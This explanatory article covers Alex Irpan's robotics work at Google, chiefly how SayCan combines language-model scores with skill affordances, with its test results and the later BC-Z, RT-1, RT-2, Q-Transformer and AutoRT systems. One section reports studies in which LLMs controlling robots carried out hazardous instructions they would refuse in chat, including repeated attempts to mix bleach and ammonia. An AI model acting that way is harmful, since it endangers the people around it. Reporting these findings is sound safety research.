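# Alex Irpan, SayCan and the use of language models to plan for robots

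## How SayCan turns a request into robot actions

Alex Irpan is a machine-learning researcher. He joined Google in 2016, after a computer science degree at Berkeley, and spent eight years on its robotics team, as he recounts in *Switching to AI Safety* (2024). Most of what he has said publicly about that work is on his personal blog.

SayCan is a robot system that Irpan and 44 co-authors published in April 2022. They worked at Google and at Everyday Robots, a sister company that built the hardware. A person makes a request in ordinary words, such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?", and a one-armed robot on wheels carries out a series of steps, in this case fetching a sponge. The plan comes from a large language model (LLM), which learns to predict text and can also assign a probability to any phrase. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022), the paper that describes the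 system, mostly used PaLM, then the most powerful LLM Google had announced.

An LLM on its own handles such a request badly. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) reports that GPT-3 answered the request about the spill with "You could try using a vacuum cleaner", while FLAN, an earlier Google model, replied with an apology for having spilled the drink. The first answer is no use to a robot that has no vacuum cleaner and could not operate one. Nothing in the LLM's training text describes this particular robot or the room it is in. The LLM lacks grounding, which means that its output is not tied to what the robot can do and what is around it.

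SayCan grounds the LLM through skills. A skill is a short robot behaviour with a text label, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table", and the controller that carries it out is its policy. Each skill also has an affordance, which in SayCan means the estimated probability that the skill will succeed from the robot's current situation. One way to get this estimate is through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. It can produce a value function, which is a learned estimate of future reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount for later rewards, the expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, where p is the probability of success, so the value function can serve as an affordance.

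### Choosing the next skill

Most people know LLMs as programs that write text freely. SayCan uses the LLM mainly to score text that already exists, namely the labels on a fixed list of skills. The team wrote a prompt in the form of a dialogue, with 17 worked examples in which a person asks how the robot would do something and the robot answers with numbered skills, ending in "done". The new request goes at the end of this prompt. The system then runs a loop:

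1. The LLM gives a probability to every skill label as the next step of the plan.
2. For each skill, a separate function gives the affordance in the robot's current state.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers and selects the skill with the highest product.
4. The robot executes that skill.
5. The program appends the skill's label to the prompt and returns to the first step, stopping when "done" has the highest product.

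The quantity that the team wanted was the probability that a skill makes progress on the user's request. Their formula for it is:

p(progress | request, state, label) ∝ p(skill succeeds | state) × p(label | request)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", which is enough for ranking skills. A skill either succeeds or fails, so its chance of making progress is the chance that it succeeds times the chance that success helps, plus the chance that it fails times the chance that failure helps. Ahn and colleagues set the chance that failure helps to zero, which removes the second half of the sum, and use the LLM's probability for the label as the chance that success helps. Irpan (2022), in *Do What I Mean*, describes this more loosely, saying that the LLM estimates the best-case probability that an instruction helps and the value function corrects it.

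The assumption that a failed skill makes no progress is mostly harmless, but it ignores failures that make things worse. A failed grasp can knock over a second glass, and the formula gives that outcome the same zero as a grasp that closes on air.

The other assumption is shakier. An LLM's probability for a phrase measures how likely the phrase is as text, which is related to, but not the same as, how useful the step would be. Holtzman, West and colleagues had already described one way the two can differ in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). Different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", split the probability between them, so a correct option can lose because some of the probability goes to synonyms that are not on the list.

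Longer phrases also tend to score lower, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) compared scoring whole phrases with having the LLM choose among lettered options. They used a simulated block-moving task and a planner that keeps a set of plausible next steps and asks a person for help whenever more than one remains. On the requests where the options varied most in length, whole-phrase scoring left an average of 4.06 options open, compared with 2.17 for lettered options, and the robot had to ask for help every time. Adjusting the scores for length did not fix the problem.

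Those figures come from a different planner, so they do not show the size of SayCan's error. SayCan's labels are short and similar in structure, which probably reduces the problem. But Ahn and colleagues found that small wording errors, such as a misspelled label or "a" instead of "an", could distort the scores.

### The spill, step by step

The example below shows the effect of the multiplication. The robot has just received the request about the spilled drink, and no sponge is in view. The rescaling limits and the affordance for "done" come from the paper, while the LLM scores, the raw value and the distance are illustrative.

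| Skill label | LLM score | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The LLM scores "pick up the sponge" highest, since a person might say that next. But the camera image contains no sponge, and the value function for picking returns only 0.23. The team found that its value functions for picking had a minimum of about 0.2 when a skill was impossible and reached about 0.5 when it succeeded. To use these values as probabilities, they rescaled that range to run from 0 to 1, setting anything under 0.2 to 0 and anything over 0.5 to 1. The value of 0.23 therefore becomes (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.10.

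"Find a sponge" is a navigation skill, and its affordance depends on distance, with limits of 0 and 100 metres. The formula printed in the paper has the same expression in the numerator and denominator, so as written it always gives 1. It was probably meant to fall steadily from 1 at the robot's position to 0 at 100 metres, in which case 0.90 corresponds to a sponge about 10 metres away. "Find a sponge" has the highest product, 0.27, which is nearly five times the product for picking up a sponge when none is there.

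The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) shows a real example of this. The LLM rates picking up the sponge highest, but the affordance for that skill is low, so the robot goes to find a sponge first.

The robot drives to the sponge, and the program adds "1. find a sponge" to the prompt. Now the camera sees a sponge on the counter. The value function for picking it up rises to, say, 0.44, which rescales to 0.80, and the LLM's scores shift because the plan already has a first step. With the user 10 metres away, the illustrative numbers might be:

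| Skill label | LLM score | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| Bring it to you | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.030 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

This table omits "find a sponge" because a separate rule bars skills the robot has already completed. Without the rule, a robot standing beside the sponge would get a near-perfect affordance for travelling to it, and if the picking function gave a bad reading, the robot might choose "find a sponge" repeatedly.

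The remaining steps are "bring it to you", "put down the sponge" and "done". The affordance of "done" is fixed at 0.1, so even an LLM score of 0.90 gives it a product of only 0.09, and the plan ends only if every other skill's product is lower. This low affordance lets the robot stop when nothing else is feasible, but makes it hard for "done" to outscore a useful step that is still available.

Google Research's *PaLM-SayCan* demonstration includes scores for a very similar request, from someone who has spilled an orange soda and wants something to clean it up. At the first step, "find a sponge" has a combined score of 1.00, "find an orange soda" has 0.14, and the other options shown have 0.00. The robot then picks up the sponge, brings it over, puts it down and finishes, and the winning skill scores 1.00 each time. The scores are presumably rescaled, since "done" also reaches 1.00, which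 a raw product with an affordance of 0.1 could not. The demonstration also adds a stage to the basic loop, in which the LLM writes a sentence interpreting the request, here that it will bring the sponge, before scoring the skills with that sentence in the prompt.

One weakness of the loop is that the program appends a skill's label to the prompt after the robot attempts it, whether or not the attempt worked. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a step in the plan, and the LLM will tend to favour "bring it to you" next. New camera images affect the affordances, but the LLM receives no information about the failure. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not easily recover when a skill fails despite a high value.

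### Which parts were learned

In SayCan's main system, picking was the only physical skill that relied on learned control, and its controller and affordance were trained separately. The policy that moved the arm came from imitation learning, where a system learns to copy recorded successful behaviour (the paper calls this behavioural cloning). The value function came from reinforcement learning on the same skill, largely in simulation. The team combined them because the imitation policies succeeded more often, while reinforcement learning supplied the value estimates that SayCan needed. The estimate of whether a grasp would work therefore came from training one controller, while a different controller made the grasp. The team also chose the limits for rescaling these estimates by trial. Both are further reasons to treat the affordance as a useful score and not as an exact probability.

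The robot navigated using classical planning, meaning conventional route-finding software, and the team assumed that the locations of objects were known in advance. To carry out "find a sponge," the robot therefore looked up the sponge's coordinates and drove there without searching.

Placing was also programmed. The arm follows a planned path downward until the gripper touches a surface, and then the gripper opens. The team gave placing a fixed affordance of 1, reasoning that the LLM has already learned from language that putting something down comes after picking it up. In the second table, only the LLM's low score of 0.03 keeps the robot from trying to put down a sponge it has not yet picked up.

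The LLM received no robot training for SayCan. It had learned from text that sponges go with spills, and the examples in the prompt showed it what format to use. In April 2022, Irpan thought that generating the language was the easy part of SayCan and that the value function and the policy were the hard parts. Adding a skill required a policy, an affordance, a label and an example in the prompt, but no retraining of the LLM. The design could also accept a better controller later, including the models Google went on to build that output movements directly.

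### Marcus's objection

In an essay responding to Google's publicity, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, called the project "incredibly cool" but doubted that anyone should be doing it. He argued that LLMs misread people, and that a misreading that is silly on a screen could do serious damage when the LLM directs a robot. He credited the team with checking whether an action is feasible, but complained that nobody had checked whether it *should* be done. A user might ask the robot to put the cat in the dishwasher, or might say "put it in the dishwasher", meaning a plate, and the LLM might take "it" to mean the cat.

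Neither accident could have happened with the robot of 2022. It had no skill labelled "pick up the cat", and the LLM could not add one because it only ranks the labels on the list. According to a WIRED report reproduced by Brown University (2022), the limited set of tasks helps to keep the LLM's misunderstandings from becoming errant behaviour. Vanhoucke (2022), writing as Google's head of robotics research in *Making robots more helpful with language*, described the system as "constrained to commands that are safe for a robot to perform", with force limits and emergency stops as further protection. A misunderstanding within these limits can be harmless, as when the robot brings chips instead of a drink.

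This protection comes from the list of skills being short. Ahn and colleagues name the range and capability of the skills as the system's main bottleneck, so the obvious way to improve SayCan is to lengthen the list. But each added skill is another action the robot could wrongly take when a request is misunderstood.

A list of harmless skills also does not guarantee a harmless plan. Picking up an object, moving and putting it down are each harmless, but together they can leave the object somewhere it should not be. Ren and colleagues give the example of someone telling a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. With suitable skills, SayCan could give a high product to every step of a plan that puts the metal bowl in the microwave. It also cannot ask which bowl the person meant, because its loop always selects the highest-scoring skill,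 however narrow the lead. Ren and colleagues built a planner that would stop and ask the person which bowl to use.

Marcus was right about the formula on the central point. An affordance measures feasibility. The value function learns from a reward of 1 when the robot does what the label describes, regardless of the consequences. If a robot were good at lifting cats, the affordance for lifting the cat would be high. The team did discard training recordings in which the robot hit its surroundings, but that concerns how the robot performs a skill, not whether the request was wise.

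Later experiments support this. *HazardArena* (2026) tested π0, a model that produces robot movements directly, on pairs of safe and unsafe instructions that called for similar movements. After training on safe tasks alone, the real robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. These results are what one would expect if competence at a task carries almost no information about harm. When the researchers added training in refusal, the robot completed only 0.4% of the unsafe tasks, and its completion rate on safe tasks hardly changed. They warn that a low completion rate does not by itself prove refusal, since a robot can begin something dangerous and fail to finish it.

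The other factor in SayCan's product is the LLM's score. The LLM was trained on a good deal of text about cats and dishwashers, and it might give a harmful step a low score, but nothing in SayCan's design makes it do so. None of the examples in the paper's prompt shows the robot declining a request, and in one it carries a knife to a table without comment.

The much stronger and more carefully trained LLMs of 2026 have not resolved this either. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven of them a small set of hazardous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when the request came as text, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot. In the setup most like SayCan, where the LLM had to write a short program from ready-made pick-and-place commands, the models refused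 25% of the time. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the study used only five tasks, each with a single wording, but trials on a physical robot showed the same drop.

The transcripts are close to Marcus's worry about LLMs that "fail to fully appreciate the implications of your request". In one set of trials on the physical robot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on a bottle of bleach and a bottle of ammonia in 21 of 22 trials, and in 18 of those 21 it then tried to pour them into the same cup.

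Something other than the affordance therefore has to check for harm. Google's robotics researchers, including Irpan, later added such a check in *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024). They gave an LLM a written list of safety rules and had it reject proposed tasks that broke them, but conceded that models instructed this way offer "no guarantees on safety".

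## Irpan's part in SayCan and what the kitchen tests showed

An appendix to the SayCan paper states what each of the 45 authors did. Irpan set up and led the autonomous data collection, verified the data that the robots collected, and wrote parts of the paper. The appendix also groups people by type of work, and lists Irpan under robot-learning infrastructure (with 26 others) and manipulation policies (with 11 others). It does not list Irpan among the five people who designed or implemented SayCan itself (Karol Hausman, Brian Ichter, Sergey Levine, Alexander Toshev and Fei Xia) or among those who ran the evaluations.

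By the team's own account, Irpan worked on the robot's side of SayCan, on the controllers and the recordings they learned from, and did not devise the method for choosing skills. The order of names on the paper doesn't clarify his role further. The preprint lists everyone alphabetically. The conference version puts Ichter first and Irpan ninth, but Irpan is within a run of 22 names that is also alphabetical.

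### Where the training data came from

Human operators recorded most of the demonstrations used to train SayCan's imitation policies. An operator held virtual-reality controllers, guiding the robot's arm with hand movements and its base with a joystick. They recorded 68,000 demonstrations over 11 months with 10 robots.

Each of those demonstrations required a person as well as a robot. Irpan led the autonomous collection, in which robots ran policies the team had already trained. The robots made 276,000 attempts, and the team kept only the successes, about 12,000 (4%). These made up 15% of the 80,000 recordings used in the final training.

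The 4% shows how little of the robots' unsupervised work was useful for imitation, but it is not the success rate of SayCan's finished picking policy. Besides attempts with collisions, the team discarded those in which the robot disturbed unrelated objects or had an instruction it could not carry out. Some attempts presumably came from early, weak policies, since the team was testing a single instruction in April 2021 and hundreds a year later. Somebody had to check the recordings because a policy trained by imitation will copy a failed grasp as readily as a good one. The team did not report how the policy performed without the extra 12,000, so their value is unknown.

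This was typical of Irpan's research. He wrote on his website in 2023 that much of his work was about using real robot time efficiently and collecting robot data over long periods.

### BC-Z, the earlier system

SayCan's imitation policies used a network design similar to one that Irpan had helped to develop for *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022). *BC-Z* tested whether a robot could follow a short command for a task that nobody had demonstrated to it. Eric Jang and Irpan are the paper's equal first authors.

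In BC-Z, a sentence encoder already trained on text turns a command such as "place sponge in tray" into a list of 512 numbers. A control network takes those numbers and the camera image and outputs arm movements ten times a second. Commands with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the network has some chance of handling a command that was not in its training data.

The team collected 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks. For the first 11,108, an operator performed the whole task. For the rest, the robot tried the task under its current policy and the operator took over when a mistake seemed likely. The team did 16 rounds of this, retraining the policy on the enlarged dataset each time. The corrections improved the policy more than full demonstrations did. On a set of eight tasks, a policy trained on an even mix of the two succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 23% for a policy trained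 on the same number of full demonstrations.

The main result was an average success rate of 44% on 24 tasks that had no demonstrations. That average excludes the tasks at which the robot never succeeded. Over all 28 tasks in the paper's results, the average was 38% with one distracting object on the table and 32% with four or five.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the robot's failures came from language or control. For 21 of the training tasks, they compared a policy that received the encoded sentence with one that received only an identification number for the task. Success was 40% with the sentence and 42% with the number, so interpreting the command caused few of the failures and most had to come from control. The robot usually moved towards the right object and then failed in the last centimetre, for instance by not closing the gripper. By April 2022 Irpan therefore had evidence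 from his own work that control was the harder problem, although BC-Z's commands were simple verb-and-noun phrases that needed no planning.

### Results in two kitchens

The SayCan team tested the full system on 101 requests in a real office kitchen and in a mock-up of it where the robots had learned their skills. The tests used 15 objects and five locations. For the planning success rate, three raters judged whether each plan could fulfil the request. For the execution success rate, three raters watched a video and judged whether the robot had fulfilled it. Each counted as a success if at least two of the three raters said yes.

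| Type of request | Example | Mock kitchen: planned | Mock kitchen: executed | Real kitchen: planned | Real kitchen: executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | "Let go of the coke can" | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Indirect nouns | "Bring me a fruit" | 67% | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Varied verbs | "Restock the rice chips on the far counter" | 100% | 93% | 93% | 73% |
| Steps spelled out | "Pick up the apple and bring it to me" | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
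| Varied starting states | "Put the coke on the counter", can already in hand | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Crowd-sourced | "My favorite drink is redbull, bring one" | 87% | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| Long tasks | "How would you bring me two different sodas?" | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
| All 101 requests | | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

Most rows contain 15 requests and the row for starting states has 11, so a single request shifts a row's score by 7 to 9 percentage points and small differences mean little. The rows for the real kitchen add up to 80 correct plans and 59 completed requests, or 79% and 58%, slightly below the totals the team reported.

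SayCan did worse with nouns than with verbs, probably because the LLM had 20 objects and places to choose from but only six verbs. Most failures on long tasks happened because the LLM ended the plan too soon, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects, even though "done" had a low affordance.

To find out what the affordances contributed, the team removed them and had the robot take whichever skill the LLM scored highest. Planning success in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest when the starting state varied, with correct plans falling from seven out of 11 to two. That makes sense, because SayCan's basic prompt does not tell the LLM where the robot is or what it is holding. In another version without affordances, the LLM wrote each step freely and a program matched that step to the most similar skill label. Planning success was then 74%, so affordances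 added 10 or 17 points, depending on the comparison.

Removing the LLM reduced performance much more. When the team gave each full request directly to the imitation policy, the robot completed none of the 101. When a program first matched the request to the closest known command, the robot completed 9%, all of them requests for a single skill.

### Did a better language model halve the errors?

The version of SayCan released in April 2022 used FLAN, and Google switched to PaLM that August, according to *Google AI integrates PaLM with robotics SayCan update* (2022). On the project page for the earlier version, Ahn and colleagues reported 70% planning success and 61% execution success on 101 tasks. With PaLM, the mock-kitchen figures rose to 84% for planning and 74% for execution.

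Immediately after giving the success rates for planning and execution, Ichter and Hausman described this as a 50% reduction in errors. That is about right for planning, where wrong plans fell from 30 of the 101 requests to 16. It is too high for execution, where failures fell by one third, from 39 to 26.

They claimed the same reduction relative to PaLM without affordances. Wrong plans fell by half, from 33 to 16, compared with the version that took the LLM's highest-scoring skill, but by 38%, from 26 to 16, compared with the version that matched freely written steps to skill labels.

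Execution improved less in proportion because the better LLM did not improve the robot's handling of objects. With FLAN, the robot completed 62 of the 71 requests it had planned correctly (87%). With PaLM, it completed 75 of 85 (88%), so nearly all of the gain in execution came from more correct plans.

### Was language the easy part?

In an April 2022 blog post, written before the results with PaLM, Irpan described language generation as the easy part of SayCan. Irpan also wrote that "LLMs are not the bottleneck in SayCan" and that robot capabilities had a lot of room to improve even if LLMs did not.

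The test results available at the time do not fit this well. With FLAN, 30 of the 39 failed requests had a wrong plan. The paper does not divide those 30 between the LLM and the affordances, but changing the LLM was enough to cut total failures by 13. The LLM was a good candidate for the bottleneck, if that means the part you would replace first to raise the score.

The paper also attributes 65% of errors with PaLM to the LLM and 35% to the affordances. This looks like stronger evidence against Irpan than it is, because the percentages cover only the 16 wrong plans. A rough count of all 26 failures in the mock kitchen would be:

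- about 10 in which the LLM was at fault
- about 6 in which an affordance was at fault
- about 10 in which the plan was correct but the robot failed to carry it out

Irpan had named the value function and the policy as the hard parts. Together, these robot-side parts account for about 16 of the 26 failures.

The real kitchen results strengthen his case, because what the LLM had learned from text carried over to the new room much better than the robot's skills did. Planning success fell by only 3 percentage points, while execution success fell by 14. According to the row-by-row figures, the number of correct plans that the robot failed to complete rose from 10 to 21. The gap widened most for requests with the steps spelled out, where planning stayed at 93% and execution dropped from 87% to 47%.

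The gap between planning and execution was wider for tasks with drawers. The team added skills for opening and closing a drawer and for moving objects in and out of it, and added a few examples to the prompt. In 21 trials, every plan was correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the tasks. It often failed to open the drawer wide enough or to close it fully, and it never succeeded when asked to put away both a Coke and a Pepsi.

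*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing the claim directly. Irpan and the rest of the team kept SayCan's planner and changed only the policy that handled objects. They trained all three policies on the same data and tested them on SayCan's 15 long requests, which take about ten steps each. Planning success was 87% in every case. The table gives execution success in the kitchen that the training area was modeled on and in one that was new to the robot.

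| Policy design | Familiar kitchen | New kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Gato | 33% | 0% |
| BC-Z | 53% | 13% |
| RT-1 | 67% | 67% |

Even when planning was equally good, the number of completed requests in the new kitchen ranged from none to ten out of 15. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Part of the reason is that errors compound over a long task. These requests involve an average of 2.4 steps in which the robot handles an object. Suppose each of these steps succeeds 82% of the time, independently of the others, and nothing else goes wrong. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.82^2.4, or about 62%, which is close to BC-Z's eight completions from 13 correct plans in the familiar kitchen. At 90% per step, the figure is 78%, close to RT-1's ten out of 13. The per-step rates are illustrative, but they show how a modest improvement in control can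 considerably increase the chance of completing a task.

The language side of SayCan also took little work. In a text-only simulation with 50 instructions, its planning success was 10% with no examples in the prompt, 64% with one and 82% with four. With a slightly different prompt from the original, Brohan and colleagues got 87% planning success on the long requests instead of 73%. PaLM also planned correctly for 8 of 9 requests translated into Chinese, French and Spanish, though nobody had designed SayCan to handle those languages. Everything on the robot's side took more work, and the picking policy alone drew on 11 months of demonstrations.

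A larger LLM did not always help much, either. When PaLM wrote its steps freely, without affordances, the smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, planned 38% of this set of requests correctly. The version with 62 billion parameters planned 72% correctly, and the full model, with 540 billion, planned 74%.

The team had defined 551 skills but tested SayCan with those that already worked well and combined easily into longer tasks. They left drawers out of the main test because the robot was too inconsistent with them. The success rates of 84% and 74% therefore apply to requests that the robot had a fair chance of fulfilling. They do not measure the share of possible kitchen requests that SayCan could attempt.

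Leaving out unreliable skills also makes the robot's policies look better than they were, because it removes many of their failures. Language mistakes then make up a larger share of the failures that remain. Irpan was too dismissive of the LLM if the aim was a higher score on those 101 requests, but he was right that the difficulty lay in the skills if the aim was a robot that could do more kinds of work. The SayCan team also considered the skills the main bottleneck.

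## Google's later robot systems and Irpan's work on them

SayCan used its LLM only to choose the next skill from a list. Over the next two years, Google's robotics researchers also tried giving LLMs feedback on how each skill had gone, training related models to output the robot's movements, and letting LLMs decide what robots should practise. Irpan did not work on the feedback research, but he worked on the movement models and was one of two lead contributors to the practice system. He also helped develop a reinforcement learning method that could replace both the affordances and the picking policy in SayCan.

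### Reporting failures to the planner

SayCan gave its LLM no feedback on whether a skill had failed. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) used an image classifier to check whether each skill had worked, and the program added the result to the prompt as text before the LLM chose again. The program could also add a list of the objects in view, or a person's answer to a question from the LLM. None of this required retraining the LLM. Irpan is not among the paper's 17 authors.

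The team ran 120 trials with SayCan's robot in an office kitchen. In some of them, people deliberately made a skill fail.

| Type of task | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Handling and driving | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Drawers | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Handling objects, forced failures | 13% | 25% | 33% |
| Handling and driving, forced failures | 0% | 25% | 75% |
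| Drawers, forced failures | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| All trials | 31% | 49% | 60% |

SayCan was bound to do badly when someone forced a failure, so the overall gap depends partly on how many such trials the team included. Feedback also helped in the undisturbed trials, but less. People described what the robot could see to produce the object lists, so the column with only success reports is the better guide to what an automatic system could do in 2022.

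Feedback can be wrong. If it reports that a finished step failed, the robot repeats the step. A false report of success leaves the LLM with the same incorrect record of completed steps it would have had in SayCan. The LLM also sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed skills for objects that were not there. But it could also use feedback to change the plan sensibly. In a tabletop test, the robot failed to lift a purple block, a person said the block was too heavy, and the LLM proposed finding a lighter one.

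A better planner can still only retry the skills the robot has. Huang and colleagues noted that the controllers would limit the system however well the LLM reasoned. Irpan had written something similar about SayCan three months earlier.

### Movements written as text

RT-1, the controller that performed so well in SayCan's long kitchen tasks, learned from about 130,000 demonstrations recorded with 13 robots over 17 months. It takes the last six camera images and a command, and outputs a movement three times a second. Brohan and colleagues divided each part of a movement, such as how far the arm moves left, into 256 bins. The network picks one bin for each part, much as an LLM picks the next piece of text. Irpan worked on evaluations, network architecture and infrastructure, according to the contribution list.

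RT-1 carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of 21 new ones. BC-Z's design, trained on the same data, managed 72% and 19%. The new instructions paired familiar verbs and objects in new ways, so they tested whether the robot could recombine what it had learned. RT-1 could not produce a motion absent from its data. Variety in the data mattered a great deal. When the team removed a quarter of the tasks but kept 97% of the demonstrations, average performance on new tasks, cluttered scenes and new backgrounds fell from 73% to 54%. Removing about half the demonstrations but keeping every task had only a slightly larger effect, reducing the average from 73% to 50%.

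The next system started from models that had already learned from images and text on the web. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, trained two of them, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, to control the robot directly. They called the result a vision-language-action model, meaning one model that takes images and text and outputs robot movements. To make this work, they turned movements into text:

1. A movement has seven continuous parts: the change in the gripper's position along three axes, its rotation about three axes, and how far the gripper opens. The program assigns each part to one of 256 bins.
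2. An eighth number marks whether the robot should stop because the task is finished.
3. The program writes the eight numbers in a row, for example "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255".
4. Each bin number gets a token, which is the unit of text that these models read and write. PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1,000. For PaLM-E, the team reassigned the 256 tokens that it used least.
5. In training, the model sees a camera image and a question asking what action the robot should take to follow an instruction. The correct answer is the string of numbers from the demonstration.
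6. On the robot, the program allows only valid movement tokens, converts them back into a movement, and sends the model a new image.

In the example, the first number is the stop marker and the next three give the change in position. Suppose the range is 10 cm in either direction. Each bin is then about 0.8 mm wide. The gripper hardly moves along the first axis, goes back about 3 mm along the second and moves forward about 7 mm along the third. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, compared with RT-1's 35 million. It was too big to run on the robot, so it ran on Google's servers and sent the robot one to three commands a second.

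RT-2 performed about as well as RT-1 on familiar tasks. Its two versions scored 91% and 93%, and RT-1 scored 92%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, both versions of RT-2 averaged 62% and RT-1 averaged 32%. Another test used commands, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, that required knowledge missing from the robot data. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time and RT-1 17%, but the PaLI-X version succeeded only 25% of the time on commands that needed arithmetic.

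Much of this came from the web training. A smaller RT-2 trained from scratch, without web data, averaged 9% in the unfamiliar settings. The largest version averaged 63% when its final training stage mixed web data with the robot data, and 52% when that stage used robot data alone. However, PaLM-E's earlier training had included some robot images resembling the test scenes, though not the robot's movements.

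RT-2 did not learn any new movements from the web. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding one, or grasping an object by its handle, which Brohan and colleagues attributed to too little variety of skills in the robot data. This fits Irpan's 2022 view of where the difficulty lay, since web training helped the robot understand what people wanted, but it still had to learn movements from robot data. Irpan worked on RT-2's training, evaluation, architecture and infrastructure, but the paper does not list him among its leaders or writers.

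The team also trained a version that writes a short plan before each movement. Given "I'm hungry", it writes that it will pick up a chocolate bar, then outputs the eight numbers. This combines SayCan's planner and controller in one model, but the team gave only examples and reported no success rate.

### Learning from failed attempts

RT-1 and RT-2 learn by imitation, so they can't learn from failed attempts. This is wasteful because robots working alone fail most of the time. Reinforcement learning can use a failure as evidence that some movement was a bad idea. In a 2024 blog post, Irpan wrote that robot learning had nevertheless moved towards imitation, which was easier to work with and made better use of computing power. He still thought that better general reinforcement learning methods existed, and felt "obligated to plug" one he had worked on the year before.

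Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues (2023) built this method on a modified RT-1 in *Q-Transformer*. Both networks use the transformer, the design behind LLMs. Irpan is third of the 25 authors, after two who contributed equally, and the order here is not alphabetical.

RT-1 estimates which bin a human demonstrator would have chosen. Q-Transformer estimates each bin's Q-value, the reward the robot can expect if it chooses that bin and then acts as well as it can. A successful attempt earns 1 at the end and a failed one earns 0, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.98. A guaranteed success 34 steps away is therefore worth 0.98^34, or about 0.50. Because of this discount, a Q-value is not exactly a probability of success, but the robot can still use it to rank bins.

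Eight parts with 256 bins each allow 256^8 different movements, about 1.8 × 10^19, which is far too many to compare. Q-Transformer chooses the parts one after another, so it needs only 8 × 256 = 2,048 values per movement. Write s for the current situation, s′ for the next one, r for the reward and a₁ to a₈ for the parts. The training targets are:

Q(s, a₁…aᵢ) ← max over aᵢ₊₁ of Q(s, a₁…aᵢ₊₁), for the first seven parts

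Q(s, a₁…a₈) ← r + 0.98 × max over a₁′ of Q(s′, a₁′), for the last part

The value of each of the first seven parts comes from the best available choice for the next part. The last part completes the movement, so its value comes from the reward and the best available choice for the first part of the next movement. This spreads the value of a success backwards through the attempt.

Two additions make this work on recorded data. The first pushes the values of bins that the robot did not choose towards 0, since the robot could otherwise favour a movement nobody had tried because its value was wrongly high. The second applies to recorded attempts that succeeded, and keeps the target for each movement from falling below the discounted reward that the attempt earned. In simulation, removing either addition made performance collapse.

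The main test used 38,000 successful demonstrations and 20,000 failed attempts by robots working alone. Q-Transformer had an average success rate of 56%, compared with 25% for RT-1, which learned only from the demonstrations. These figures are unweighted averages of three task categories, although Chebotar and colleagues describe them as averages over 72 tasks. Seven drawer tasks therefore count as much as 47 tasks of moving one object near another. When the categories are weighted by number of tasks, Q-Transformer still has a clear lead, with about 66% to RT-1's 42%.

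With much more data (115,000 successes and 185,000 failures), the scores were 88% and 82%. The team trained each model only once at that scale. Still, if plentiful demonstrations bring imitation that close, many researchers understandably preferred the simpler method.

Q-Transformer also worked inside SayCan. The team used its values in place of SayCan's picking affordances, which came from an older method called QT-Opt. They used a second Q-Transformer as the controller. To teach the first one which tasks were impossible, they relabeled recorded attempts with other tasks chosen at random and set the reward to 0. On long requests, using Q-Transformer instead of QT-Opt's affordances and RT-1's control raised planning success from 87% to 93% and execution success from 67% to 93%.

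The earlier figures match RT-1's results on SayCan's 15 long requests. If this was the same set, the robot went from completing ten requests to completing 14, and only one of the four extra completions can be attributed to better planning. The test is small, but it supports Irpan's claim that SayCan could improve a lot without a better LLM.

### Letting an LLM choose what to practise

RT-1's results had shown the value of varied data, which required a range of tasks. The RT-1 team had created tasks by matching verbs with objects, whereas AutoRT used an LLM to come up with them. Irpan had a larger role in AutoRT than in any of the other systems. The paper marks him and Keerthana Gopalakrishnan as equal contributors, and they are the only two people credited in all seven categories of work, from model training to leadership and writing.

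Each robot runs a loop:

1. It drives to a place where there are likely to be objects.
2. A model that takes images and text describes the scene and names five objects, such as soap, a napkin and a sponge.
3. An LLM reads the description and a set of written rules, then proposes tasks.
4. The LLM checks each proposal against the rules and against short descriptions of the available ways to carry it out. It either assigns the task to one of them or rejects it with a reason.
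5. The program picks an accepted task at random, and the robot attempts it under the control of a hand-written picking program, RT-2 or a human operator.
6. The program scores how much the recording differs from earlier data, and the robot starts again.

Some of the rules adapt Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, others require the LLM to avoid people, animals and sharp objects, and others describe the robot's limits, such as having one arm. A user can add an instruction, for example to collect gardening tasks.

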